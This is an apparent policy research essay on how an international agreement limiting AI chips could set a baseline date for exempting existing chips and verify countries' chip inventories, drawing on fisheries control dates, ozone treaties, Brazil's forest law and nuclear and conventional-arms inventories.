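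Ten weeks' notice produced a rush of nuclear tests, but the promise to stop testing then held for almost three years without an inspection agreement. Other countries could detect large nuclear explosions from a distance. Chip shipments can't be detected that way, so a chip standstill would need delivery reports from the few companies that make AI chips and checks at large data centres. To avoid a similar rush, it should begin on the day governments announce it.

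#### Provisional application

Provisional application gives the strongest protection of the three. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets parties agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. The duties are then legally binding, although a state can normally end them by giving notice that it does not intend to join. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal still ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, relying on Russia's provisional application of the treaty.

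Domestic law limits which restrictions can take effect immediately. An American president could probably apply new export controls at once under existing powers, but a ban on American companies installing chips at home might need an act of Congress. The negotiators could therefore apply reporting duties and export limits provisionally and leave the rest until ratification. But if only exports stopped, countries that make or already hold many chips could keep building while others could not.

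Provisional arrangements can also last much longer than planned. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The protocol that brought it into effect exempted many existing national laws that conflicted with its rules, and some of those exemptions survived for decades. A party with a generous chip exemption would have little reason to ratify quickly if the exemption already applied provisionally. Drafters could make the exemption lapse for any party that had not ratified by a fixed date.

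## Setting the baseline in the past

If the cutoff date has already passed, negotiators can publish it on the first day of talks, because nobody can still install chips before it. Chips bought after the date are not exempt, so e is zero in the rule for buying early. With the earlier numbers, an owner who bought early would expect to lose 38, and so would buy only the chips it wanted anyway. The date should fall before the first public signal of a limit, since a later date would also exempt chips that well-informed buyers installed in the hope of an exemption.

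An earlier baseline date exempts far fewer AI chips. If the stock doubles every nine months, a baseline one year in the past exempts about 40% of today's capacity, and a baseline two years in the past exempts about 16%. The rest comes under the rules for new chips. If those rules require only monitoring, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the owners of later chips lose fairly little. If they require owners to switch chips off, moving the date back a year would shut down more than half of the world's AI capacity.

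### Past baselines in environmental law

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and measured most countries' cuts from their 1986 levels. Formal talks on the limits had begun only in December 1986, so a CFC maker that expected them had almost no time to raise its 1986 output. The clause for unfinished plants was the main way to add to a country's 1986 baseline later.

The United States also used a past baseline for methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers use on soil and stored crops. According to EPA, the government announced in February 1992 that it would consider a phase-out, and from 1994 it froze production and consumption at 1991 levels. A company that doubled its output in 1992 would have sold more for two years but would not have raised the national ceiling.

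The European Union's deforestation regulation bars companies from selling cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood in the EU if they come from land deforested after December 31, 2020. The European Commission proposed the law in November 2021, almost a year after that cutoff, and the EU adopted it in 2023. A farmer who responded to the proposal by rushing to clear forest would only have shut that land's produce out of the EU market. Farmers did have some earlier warning, because the Commission had said in 2019 that it would look at new measures. The EU postponed compliance in 2024 and again in 2025, which gave companies more time to trace their suppliers, but it kept the same cutoff for deforestation.

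### Control dates in American fisheries

American fishery managers have used past dates to discourage speculative entry for decades. Eight regional councils propose rules for fishing in federal waters, and the National Marine Fisheries Service approves them. When a council begins considering limits on who may fish, it often announces a control date. Fishing after that date may not count towards a permit or quota. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Summary of Control Dates for Limiting Entry in Pacific Council Managed Fisheries* (2024) explains that the date guarantees nothing to boats that fished before it, and that the council may later choose another date or drop the plan.

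The council adopted March 9, 2000 as a control date for tuna, billfish and sharks because it knew that "there is often a rush" into any fishery that is about to get a management plan. The official notice appeared 12 weeks after that date. For a 2017 control date on fishing gear, the gap was seven months. Massachusetts used an emergency rule for its 1992 control dates, to prevent what the Code of Massachusetts Regulations calls a surge of licence applicants.

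Nobody seems to have measured how much speculative entry control dates prevent. That would require comparing a fishery that had a control date with a similar one that didn't, and the available figures only show that many boats entered anyway. The control date for the Atlantic scallop fishery was November 1, 2004. *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Atlantic Sea Scallop Fishery; Amendment 11* (Federal Register, 2008) reports that the number of boats landing scallops under a general permit grew from 181 in 1994 to more than 600 in 2005, the first full year after the control date. Much of that growth must have come before the date, and two figures eleven years apart don't show whether it slowed afterwards.

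The Federal Register's *Limited Access Management of Federal Fisheries In and Off Alaska* (1995) describes a notice published on September 5, 1990, which set a control date ten days later for groundfish, crab and halibut. The notice promised "due consideration" to boats that were under construction or contract and landed fish by January 1992, a deadline the council later moved to February 9. When the council drafted the limit, it let in any boat that had landed fish by that February, so an owner who ignored the 1990 notice could still qualify. The revised plan excluded another 494 boats that entered between February 1992 and June 1994, equal to about a fifth of the average fleet from 1988 to 1991. Some of their owners were probably gambling on a later date, but boats also enter and leave a fishery every year for ordinary reasons.

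The council's first plan also failed because its baseline was too generous, even though it was set in the past. The plan would have admitted any boat that had landed fish since 1980. That was about 13,500 boats, while some 2,500 had permits in a typical year. The agency rejected the plan. A chip agreement could make the same mistake by crediting each party with every chip it had ever owned, including those it had scrapped or sold. Counting the stock on one past day avoids this.

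The best evidence that control dates influence owners comes from Pacific whiting. In November 2003 the Pacific council set a control date for its trawl fishery, and the quota system began in 2011. The Federal Register's *Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery; Trawl Rationalization Program* (2013) reports that many owners later told the agency how the date had affected their business decisions. But those owners had quota at stake when they testified, and the agency admitted that it could not distinguish speculative fishing from ordinary fishing.

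### Baselines in years still to come

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a different CFC baseline, the average of 1995 to 1997, a period still years away when governments agreed on it. The parties made a similar distinction for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses and harm the ozone layer less. Developed countries' HCFC baseline used 1989 figures plus a small percentage of their CFC use that year, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C*. EPA's *Montreal Adjustment* reports that the original schedule for developing countries froze production at 2015 levels, so a factory built in 2012 would have raised its country's limit.

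In 2007 the parties brought the baseline forward to the average of 2009 and 2010, with a freeze in 2013 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XIX/6*). This left about 15 months to expand before the counting started. ACR Latinoamérica's *Recent trends in global emissions of HCFCs and HFCs* summarises research that found no marked rise in HCFC emissions between 2007 and 2012, when they stayed between 0.76 and 0.79 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. That is some evidence against a rush, but emissions lag production because gas escapes from equipment over its whole life and when the owner scraps it. A factory's extra output in 2009 might not show up in the air for a decade.

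The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Protocol to HFCs, gave China and most other developing countries a baseline period of 2020 to 2022. A 2020 article in the trade journal China Chemical Reporter, *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation*, reported that some Chinese producers had sped up construction so that new plants would be running before the baseline years and could compete for larger quotas. In 2019 alone, the industry added 170,000 tonnes of yearly capacity for three common HFCs. Demand for air conditioners was also growing, so some of those plants would have been built anyway.

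On December 28, 2021, China's government banned new plants for five HFCs from January 1, 2022, two years before the treaty's freeze, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs* notes that some projects already in the pipeline were exempt from the ban. Existing plants could still run at full capacity through 2022, the last baseline year.

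China's HFC consumption in 2023 was 85% of its ceiling, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, so even after a 10% cut due in 2029 it could use more than it did in 2023. This gap is weak evidence that China deliberately inflated its baseline, because the formula would have produced some of it anyway. The formula lets developing countries add 65% of their HCFC baseline to their actual HFC use. The Green Cooling Initiative's *Risks to environmental integrity of the Paris Agreement* (2021) explains that negotiators expected countries to still be using that much HCFC in 2020, but many had cut faster with money from an international fund.

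Carbon credits provide better evidence that factories respond to this kind of incentive. Under a United Nations scheme, factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making HCFC-22. According to a review published by LSE, Lambert Schneider (2011) found that the credits appeared to have led plants to produce more of the gas. A chip baseline in a future year would similarly reward owners for installing extra chips, which they could also use.

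### When the records are poor

Records for a past date are harder to collect than records for a future one, because nobody knew at the time that they would matter. But this also makes them harder to manipulate. Alaska's plan relied on landing reports that boats already had to file with the state or federal government. An owner who thought the official record was wrong had to produce a copy of a report from the time. The closest equivalents for chips are audited accounts, customs entries and manufacturers' delivery records, so the last day of a financial year makes a convenient baseline.

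Some claims will lack good records. The Montreal Protocol required each country to supply figures for 1986 within three months of joining, and it accepted best estimates where data were missing (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 2009). A country that joined in 1995 had to look back nine years. Estimates are riskier for chips, because a government could inflate one to get a larger exemption. A fair rule might exempt only the capacity a country can document, plus a small fixed allowance for undocumented capacity.

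Poor records can also affect who qualifies. Alaska's halibut quotas went to people who owned or leased boats, not to their crews. One reason, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (9th Cir. 1996), was that each crew member's share of the catch was hard to document. Giving the chip exemption to a chip's registered owner would be simple because ownership is easy to document, but it would favour cloud companies over the AI developers that rent from them.

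### Claims that the rule is retroactive

Owners who bought chips after the baseline but before the agreement will complain that the rule punishes purchases that were lawful at the time. American law distinguishes between penalising a past act and regulating its future consequences. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations formed under the old one. A limit on how owners may use their chips from next year would mostly be permitted as regulation of future consequences, even if the baseline is two years back, but a fine for having bought the chips would penalise a past act.

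Courts are more tolerant of retroactive laws that reach back a short way and for a good reason. In 1994 the US Supreme Court upheld a tax change that reached back slightly more than a year. In 1998 it struck down a law that made a company pay for miners' health care although the company had left coal mining in 1965. In Germany, the government announced in April 1996 that it would end a tax break for investments in ships, and the law that parliament passed months later applied to contracts signed after the announcement. The Constitutional Court accepted the earlier date in 1997 because investors would otherwise have hurried to sign contracts before the law passed.

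The Alaskan halibut case tested how far back a baseline can be set. The rule came out in November 1993 but gave quota only to people whose boats had landed fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990. A federal statute required the government to consider "present participation". One plaintiff had fished for halibut in most years since 1975 but had switched to salmon in the three qualifying years. The judges thought the gap between those years and the rule "pushed the limits of reasonableness", partly because the government had missed its own deadlines. They still upheld the rule, because counting later years would have created an "enormous" incentive to overinvest. In *Yakutat Inc v. Gutierrez*, the Ninth Circuit also sided with the government against the owners of a boat called the Blue North, who complained that they would have qualified for a cod licence if 1999 had counted.

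A three-year gap for chips would be far more disruptive, because the stock grows sixteenfold in three years at the current pace. In the United States, owners could also argue that a severe restriction takes their property without compensation. Courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A public warning before the purchase weakens the owner's expectations, and letting the owner keep running the chips under monitoring reduces the loss. Drafters can strengthen their position by warning owners early and by buying back any chips the agreement forces out of use, at cost rather than at their scarcity value.

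Foreign owners may also be able to take a government to arbitration, which many investment treaties allow. Spain cut subsidies it had promised to solar plants that were already running, and tribunals have ordered it to pay investors more than €1 billion. The claims were strong because of those promises. A government that wants to keep the option of a past baseline should therefore not promise data-centre investors that their chips will stay free of limits. Parties to a chip agreement could also decide that it overrides the investment treaties between them, though the United States and China have no such treaty with each other.

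### When the date moves

A past date stops a rush only if owners believe it will hold. If the parties later move it forward to exempt chips bought in the meantime, they pardon the owners who ignored it. In the rule for buying early, e is then the chance of such a pardon. With the earlier numbers, owners rush only if they put that chance above 79%, but the threshold falls to 17% for an owner who would bear no cost from buying early (k = 0) and would lose only 20 if the chip didn't qualify. Many AI companies may be close to that position, since they can earn money from the chips while they wait.

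#### The whiting quota

The Pacific council faced strong pressure to move its whiting date. A court had ordered it to reconsider the quotas, and by 2012 the 2003 date was nine years old. The alternative most favourable to recent fishing would have shifted 17% of the quota among boats that deliver on shore and 18% among those that deliver to factory ships. The council voted unanimously to keep the 2003 date. The Pacific Fishery Management Council (2012) argued that a later date would take quota from owners who had held back because of the warning and give it to those who had expanded despite it. One member quoted a public comment that it was irrational to "subsidize the behavior" the programme was trying to suppress.

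The council moved the date by a year for fish processors because the first notices had not made clear that it applied to them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2013) upheld the final allocation. The cutoff date for AI chips could also be moved if the warning to chip owners failed to mention, for example, cloud tenants or governments.

The council also answered the charge that the date had become "stale" by saying that work on the quota had never stopped, and that councils usually replace a date only after a long break. Other dates have not lasted as well. The Pacific council set a control date for open-access groundfish in 1999 and a new one in 2006. NOAA Fisheries says control dates on the Atlantic coast are rarely rescinded but sometimes updated. If chip talks broke down for three years, a baseline from before the break would cover about 6% of the stock,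 and the parties would almost certainly abandon it.

#### Brazil's forest law

Brazil has repeatedly pardoned illegal land clearing. Its 1965 Forest Code required landowners to keep native vegetation on part of each property, and many ignored it. A new code in 2012 let owners who had cleared too much before July 22, 2008 avoid fines by joining a restoration programme, and excused small properties from much of the replanting. Britaldo Soares-Filho and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the new code cut the area owners had to restore by 58%, from 50 million to 21 million hectares.

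The 2008 cutoff for private land hasn't changed, but the cutoff for people who occupy public land has moved. A 2009 law let them obtain titles in the Amazon if they had arrived before December 2004. In 2017 Congress moved the date to July 2008. A presidential decree of December 2019 moved it again, to May 2014 and in some cases to 2018, but the decree expired because Congress didn't vote on it. Anyone deciding in 2020 whether to occupy forest still had good reason to expect a later cutoff.

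It is harder to show that the pardons caused more clearing. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon reached a low of about 4,600 square kilometres in 2012, the year of the new code. It rose 29% the next year, fell in 2014, climbed to about 13,000 in 2021, and dropped to about 6,300 by 2024. The cutoff date for private land did not change during this time, and the later rise and fall follow changes in how strictly governments enforced the law. Pardons probably encouraged some people to clear land, but enforcement seems to have mattered more. This suggests that a firm cutoff date in a chip agreement will do little to deter owners who doubt that anyone will inspect.

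The parties can make a pardon less likely by writing the date into the treaty and requiring unanimous consent to change it. Old allocations come to look arbitrary, though, as with halibut quotas that still depend on fishing before 1991, so the parties will want to review the exemptions. If a review uses recent holdings, owners will build up their holdings before it. A review could instead adjust every party's exemption by the same percentage.

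### Two countries that grow at different speeds

A past baseline also changes how the exempt stock is divided. Suppose one country holds 80 units of capacity today and triples its stock each year, while another holds 20 and increases its stock by half each year. Their combined stock grew from 40 units a year ago to 100 today, which is close to the world's actual rate of growth.

| Baseline | Faster builder | Slower builder | Total | Faster builder's share |
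|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 50% |
| One year ago | 26.7 | 13.3 | 40 | 67% |
| Today | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| One year from now | 240 | 30 | 270 | 89% |

The faster builder's stock triples each year while its rival's grows by half, so moving the baseline back one year halves the ratio between them from 4:1 to 2:1, and moving it back another year makes it 1:1. The first year's move removes 53.3 units of the faster builder's exempt capacity, or two-thirds, and 6.7 units of the slower builder's, or one-third. The United States is probably the faster builder, because the five largest American owners' share of world capacity rose during 2024 and 2025. Smuggling makes China's growth harder to judge.

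The faster builder would have several reasons to refuse a past baseline. Its companies own most of the chips that would lose their exemption, and many borrowed to buy them. It also gains from delay if the baseline is always the present day, since a year of slow talks raises its share from 80% to 89%. Fixing the baseline in the past removes that gain, but the faster builder can still reject any agreement and keep building. It would have more reason to accept a past date if it expected its rival to speed up.

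The parties could win over the faster builder by separating the baseline from the size of the exemption, multiplying each country's past holdings by the same number. Multiplying last year's figures by 2.5 gives the faster builder an allowance of 66.7 and the slower builder 33.3, for a total of 100. The slower builder has only 20 units, so it could sell its unused 13.3 to the faster builder, which would then keep every chip it owns. Neither would gain from having rushed. The whiting system allowed something similar, since boat owners could buy permits from others to add to their own catch history.

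The slower builder may prefer to use its spare allowance to catch up, in which case the faster one would have to retire chips. To avoid this, the parties could project each country's holdings forward from its own past growth. The faster builder had 8.9 units two years ago and 26.7 one year ago, so its projected holding today is 80. The rush doesn't affect this projection, because the records it uses were made before the first signal. But the method magnifies errors in those records. If the earlier record is 10% too low and the later one 10% too high, the projection would be 108, which is 34% too high.

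If neither formula is acceptable, the faster builder might settle for better treatment of the chips it installed after the baseline. Those chips could run under monitoring until they wear out, or their capacity could be reduced in steps over several years. Only the chips installed before the baseline would stay fully exempt.

Countries that had almost no chips on the baseline date would get almost nothing from any of these formulas. The whiting programme's managers dealt with a milder version of this problem by dividing 7% of the quota for whiting delivered on shore, and 43% of the quota for other species, equally among all permits. Setting aside a few percent of the exempt capacity for latecomers would leave less for the faster builder, but it might bring in countries whose refusal to join would leave chips outside the agreement.

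## Taking and checking an inventory of existing chips

The parties need to know which chips existed on the cutoff date. If the date is in the future, inspectors must be able to tell a chip installed the day before from one installed the day after. If it is in the past, nobody was counting at the time, so the parties have to count today's chips, subtract later arrivals and add back any chips that have since gone. Subtracting magnifies percentage errors. If today's count is 100, records show 60 arrivals since the cutoff, and each figure could be wrong by 3, then the stock at the cutoff was between 34 and 46, so errors of 3% and 5% have become an error of 15%.

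An agreement that exempts no chips can ignore installation dates, but it still needs a count of existing chips, or nobody can tell whether any are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if monitors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Without a later search, a mistake in the first inventory could go uncorrected for as long as the agreement lasts.

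### The register in the draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each party 120 days from entry into force to submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. For each cluster, the party lists the chips' type, quantity and location, their serial numbers "where available", and the links between them. The party must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until monitors certify its destruction, so an owner can't declare a chip scrap and then repair it in secret.

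The register has no column for the installation date, because the draft exempts no chips. Drafters who adapted the register for an exemption would need to add that column and require every party to count the chips it had on the cutoff date. If parties instead listed the chips they had after 120 days, the exempt stock would be about 35% larger than at entry into force, at the current pace of growth. The register would also have to make serial numbers compulsory, since an owner could otherwise replace an old chip with a new one of the same type without changing the entry.

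Scher and colleagues think that large clusters are much easier to find than small ones, and they are already unsure about finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents, so their appendix proposes starting with the largest. The table compares the appendix's timetable with the time each cluster would take to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the draft's limit.

| Cluster size, H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registering it |
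|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest size, each deadline falls about when a cluster of exactly that size could reach the limit. A cluster between two sizes could reach it before its deadline. For example, one of 5,000 H100-equivalents would need little more than two days but would not have to be registered until day 10. The timetable is also slower than the one in the treaty text, which requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be registered within 120 days.

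Scher and colleagues warn that declaring in stages could give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. An owner of 5,000 chips could spend the first nine days splitting them into lots too small to find. The draft prohibits this, but inspectors would have to catch it. Under an exemption, staging could also create a danger if each stage counted chips at its own deadline, because owners of small clusters would have months longer to add chips than owners of large ones. A single counting date for all sizes avoids this, even if the paperwork arrives in stages.

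### What each check can prove

A check can show that a chip was not yet installed on a certain day, which disproves a false claim about its installation date, or that it was already running, which supports a true one. Most checks do only one of these.

Sales and customs records show when a chip changed hands or crossed a border. A chip delivered in March cannot have been installed in February, but one delivered in January may still have been in its crate in February. Records from two countries are harder to falsify than records from one. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace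 the probable routes of restricted Nvidia chips to users in China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden sites using documents from suppliers of the many other specialised parts that data centres need. The delivery date of a cooling unit would also help show when a site was ready to run chips.

Chipmakers' shipment data give the firmest limit on how early a chip could have been running. Makers test each chip before selling it, and if they record the test date with the serial number, no owner can claim the chip was installed earlier. Makers also know how many chips they have shipped, but not where each one ended up. Hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Makers' private records would probably reduce that number, but each government may distrust records from the other's companies.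 Outsiders could not easily correct a false figure, since estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip output by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differ by 50%.

Electricity records are better evidence that chips were already running. A utility's meter readings are dated, and the utility usually has no stake in the exemption. If a site's steady demand rose by 14 megawatts in September and stayed there, that is good evidence for its owner's claim that 10,000 H100s started running that month. But meters don't show what used the power. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also draw large, steady loads, and that a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents draws about as much as a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions. An owner could also run older servers at full power before the cutoff and replace them with AI chips afterwards.

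Companies have been archiving satellite images for years, so a foreign government can look up what a site looked like on a past date without asking anyone's permission. The most useful feature to look for is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre shipping container. A classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that, though four is very few to generalise from. The absence of cooling equipment in an image is strong evidence that no large cluster was running that day, but an image of a finished building doesn't show whether there were chips inside.

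Inspections establish how many chips are at a site now and which ones they are. Inspectors need not read every serial number. If a fraction f of the declared chips are missing or fake, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the chips in a site's declared inventory are missing, inspectors who check a random sample of 300 have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing, even if the inventory lists 100,000 chips. Sampling declared sites cannot find chips at undeclared ones, so inspectors can detect an exaggerated inventory far more easily than an incomplete one.

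An inspection after the cutoff date is weak evidence that chips were installed before it. A server's storage drives usually record how many hours they have been powered on, but an owner can put old drives in a new server. Inspectors may also learn commercial or military secrets. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each extra check may expose valuable information, while limiting what inspectors see leaves some doubt about compliance. Reading serial numbers reveals less than watching what the chips are doing, so a basic inventory should be easier to accept than full monitoring.

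On-chip location reports would be the quickest way to learn where a chip is now. The chip answers a signal from servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal came from within about 1,000 kilometres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the main weakness as the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity. Anyone who extracts the key can impersonate the chip from another place. The reports also do not show where a chip was before someone switched the feature on.

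CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the most effective system would probably combine such signals with a small number of physical inspections. But its study was about smuggling, and a government hiding its own chips could keep them offline. The dispute over whether chipmakers can provide the feature is now mainly political. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia privately told the American congressman Bill Foster that it could meet the tracking requirements in his Chip Security Act, which the industry's trade association had publicly called "potentially infeasible". In November the bill was one of three on chip security that the Senate might add to its annual defence bill. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia is also making cloud providers in the region join a monitoring programme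 before they can become official partners.

To prove that a chip was running on the cutoff date, an owner would need several consistent records showing that the chip was factory-tested and delivered before that date, that the site drew steady power on that date, and that a chip with the same serial number was there afterwards. Large data centres could usually supply all of these records, but a university with 40 chips might have only the invoice.

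### Reasons to overstate and understate

If declaring a chip exempts it and has no other consequence, parties will overstate how many chips they have, because each invented chip lets its owner later add a new one under the exemption. Parties will understate the number if declaring a chip only brings limits on its use.

An agreement can use the same declaration to exempt chips and to make their owners pay a charge and admit inspectors. Undeclared chips get no exemption, and inspectors may seize them. This discourages owners from understating their holdings, and the charge discourages overstating because they would have to pay for chips that don't exist. The Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen proposed a similar device for land. Owners would declare its value, and the state could either tax it or buy it at that figure.

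As an illustration, suppose an exemption is worth 60 per chip, the charge and inspections cost the owner 20, and a hidden chip is worth 50. Inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a hidden chip and a 50% chance of exposing an invented one, and either discovery costs the owner 100. The table shows the expected gain per chip.

| What a declaration brings | Declare a real chip | Hide a real chip | Declare an invented chip | Likely result |
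|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption only | 60 | 20 | 10 | Overstated |
| Charge and inspections only | −20 | 20 | −70 | Understated |
| Both | 40 | 20 | −10 | Accurate |

In the last row, the charge and inspections can cost between 10 and 40. Below 10, it is profitable to report chips that don't exist, and above 40, it is profitable to hide real ones. The range depends on how well inspectors search for hidden chips. If they find only 10% of them, the range shrinks to between 10 and 20, and if they find none, it disappears.

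Governments are harder to deter from cheating than companies because a secret cluster may be worth more to them. If a hidden chip is worth 80 instead of 50, and the chance of discovery is 30%, no charge deters both kinds of cheating. The parties would have to search harder or raise the penalty, for example by cancelling the exemption for several chips for every hidden one that inspectors find.

A party could also cheat in both ways with a single declaration. If it hid 5,000 of its newest chips and declared 5,000 nonexistent ones of the same capacity elsewhere, its total would still be correct. Inspectors therefore have to match individual serial numbers with the makers' records.

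### Adding up the chips

Inspectors can test a country's declaration by estimating how many chips it should have and comparing that estimate with its register. The next table does this for an imaginary country, in thousands of H100-equivalents. The last column gives the likely error in each figure.

| Item | Amount | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' shipments to the country before the cutoff | 5,000 | 50 |
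| Chips re-exported | −400 | 40 |
| Chips that arrived through other countries | +150 | 60 |
| Chips that failed or went for scrap | −200 | 60 |
| Chips in clusters too small to register | −100 | 30 |
| Expected on the register | 4,450 | 110 |
| Declared | 4,300 | |
| Unexplained gap | 150 | |

If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 110,000. The gap of 150,000 is only a little larger. If the errors are also normally distributed, they alone would produce a shortfall at least that big about 9% of the time, so treating every such gap as cheating would mean accusing about one honest country in eleven. The gap does justify further questions, starting with the items that are both uncertain and easy to misuse. A government that had hidden chips would probably claim that they had failed, since few owners will have kept proof of what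 they scrapped before the agreement. Warranty claims and recyclers' receipts would help test that claim.

A real comparison produced a much larger gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that American officials suspect of passing on chips, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the firm's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, which left 50,000, or 37% of the imports, missing. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

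The size of gap that matters depends on what hidden chips could do that declared chips could not. If exempt chips are free of all limits, the imaginary country can already train whatever it likes on 4.3 million H100-equivalents, and another 150,000 would add about 3%. If exempt chips are monitored, the hidden ones may be the only chips it could use to break the rules secretly. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 150,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 operations in less than two hours.

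One H100-equivalent would take about 11,700 days to complete a training run of 10^24 operations. Dividing 11,700 by the number of days before discovery gives the smallest hidden stock, in H100-equivalents, that could complete the run. The table also includes higher limits from other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| Limit on training, operations | Hidden for 30 days | Hidden for 90 days | Hidden for a year |
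|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 390 | 130 | 32 |
| 10^25 | 3,900 | 1,300 | 320 |
| 10^27 | 390,000 | 130,000 | 32,000 |

With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a register that parties update every 90 days, a gap of 130 H100-equivalents between shipments and declarations would matter. That is 0.003% of the imaginary country's stock, and no comparison of shipments and declarations will be that precise. The parties would have to find the site itself through whistleblowers, interviews with technicians and surprise inspections. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the gap that matters is about 130,000 H100-equivalents, close to the likely error in the example, so adding up chips could provide useful evidence, at least at first. Better algorithms would shrink the gap that matters by a factor of three a year, at the rate Scher and colleagues cite.

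### Nuclear inventories in South Africa and North Korea

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how international inspectors then check the accounts by measuring material, examining the layout of buildings and keeping sites under surveillance. The first declaration is the hardest to check, because the inspectors were not there when the country produced the material.

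South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and submitted its first inventory that October. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to reconstruct how much highly enriched uranium its pilot plant had made since the late 1970s. At first, the amount of uranium that had gone into the plant did not match the output South Africa declared. The government supplied old operating records and let inspectors visit sites it had not declared. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. The IAEA extended its investigation, and that year it concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

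Verifying a small programme whose owner was cooperating therefore took about two years. The inventory seems to have been accurate from the start, even though it left out the bombs, because the treaty required South Africa to declare its material but not the material's history. Similarly, if a chip register left out installation dates, its quantities could be right but inspectors would not know when the chips arrived.

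North Korea submitted its first inventory in May 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium slowly turns into other elements after separation, and the proportions of these elements in samples that inspectors took at the site indicated at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The IAEA asked to see two places where it suspected North Korea was storing waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it suspended the withdrawal in June. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past production. Outsiders never established how much plutonium it had made before 1992.

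The inspectors caught the false declaration because they could date the material from its radioactive decay. Chips can't be dated as reliably, so a false installation date would be harder to expose. North Korea's refusal also shows that detecting a discrepancy may not resolve it. A chip agreement could address this in advance by making the exemption conditional on access for inspectors. A party that refused access would then lose the exemption for the disputed chips, without anyone first having to prove that it had lied.

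### Soviet tanks beyond the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed on November 19, 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each country declared what it had in that area when it signed. In the preceding months and years, the Soviet Union had moved about 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. The treaty did not prohibit this, so an accurate declaration could leave all of them out.

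The Soviet Union also reassigned several army units to coastal defence and argued that their weapons did not count towards its limits. Western governments held up ratification over this until June 1991, when the Soviet government agreed to count the weapons and promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the pieces of equipment it had moved, about a quarter of the total.

Chips are much easier to move than tanks. An owner who expected limits on declared chips could ship its chips to a country outside the agreement before the inventory and keep using them over the internet. To prevent this, the parties could count chips by owner, wherever they are, and require each party to account for every chip that left its territory after a set date before the inventory. If the exemption were generous, owners would instead bring chips into member countries in time to have them counted. Customs records are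 good evidence of both kinds of movement, since they show which way the chips went and when.
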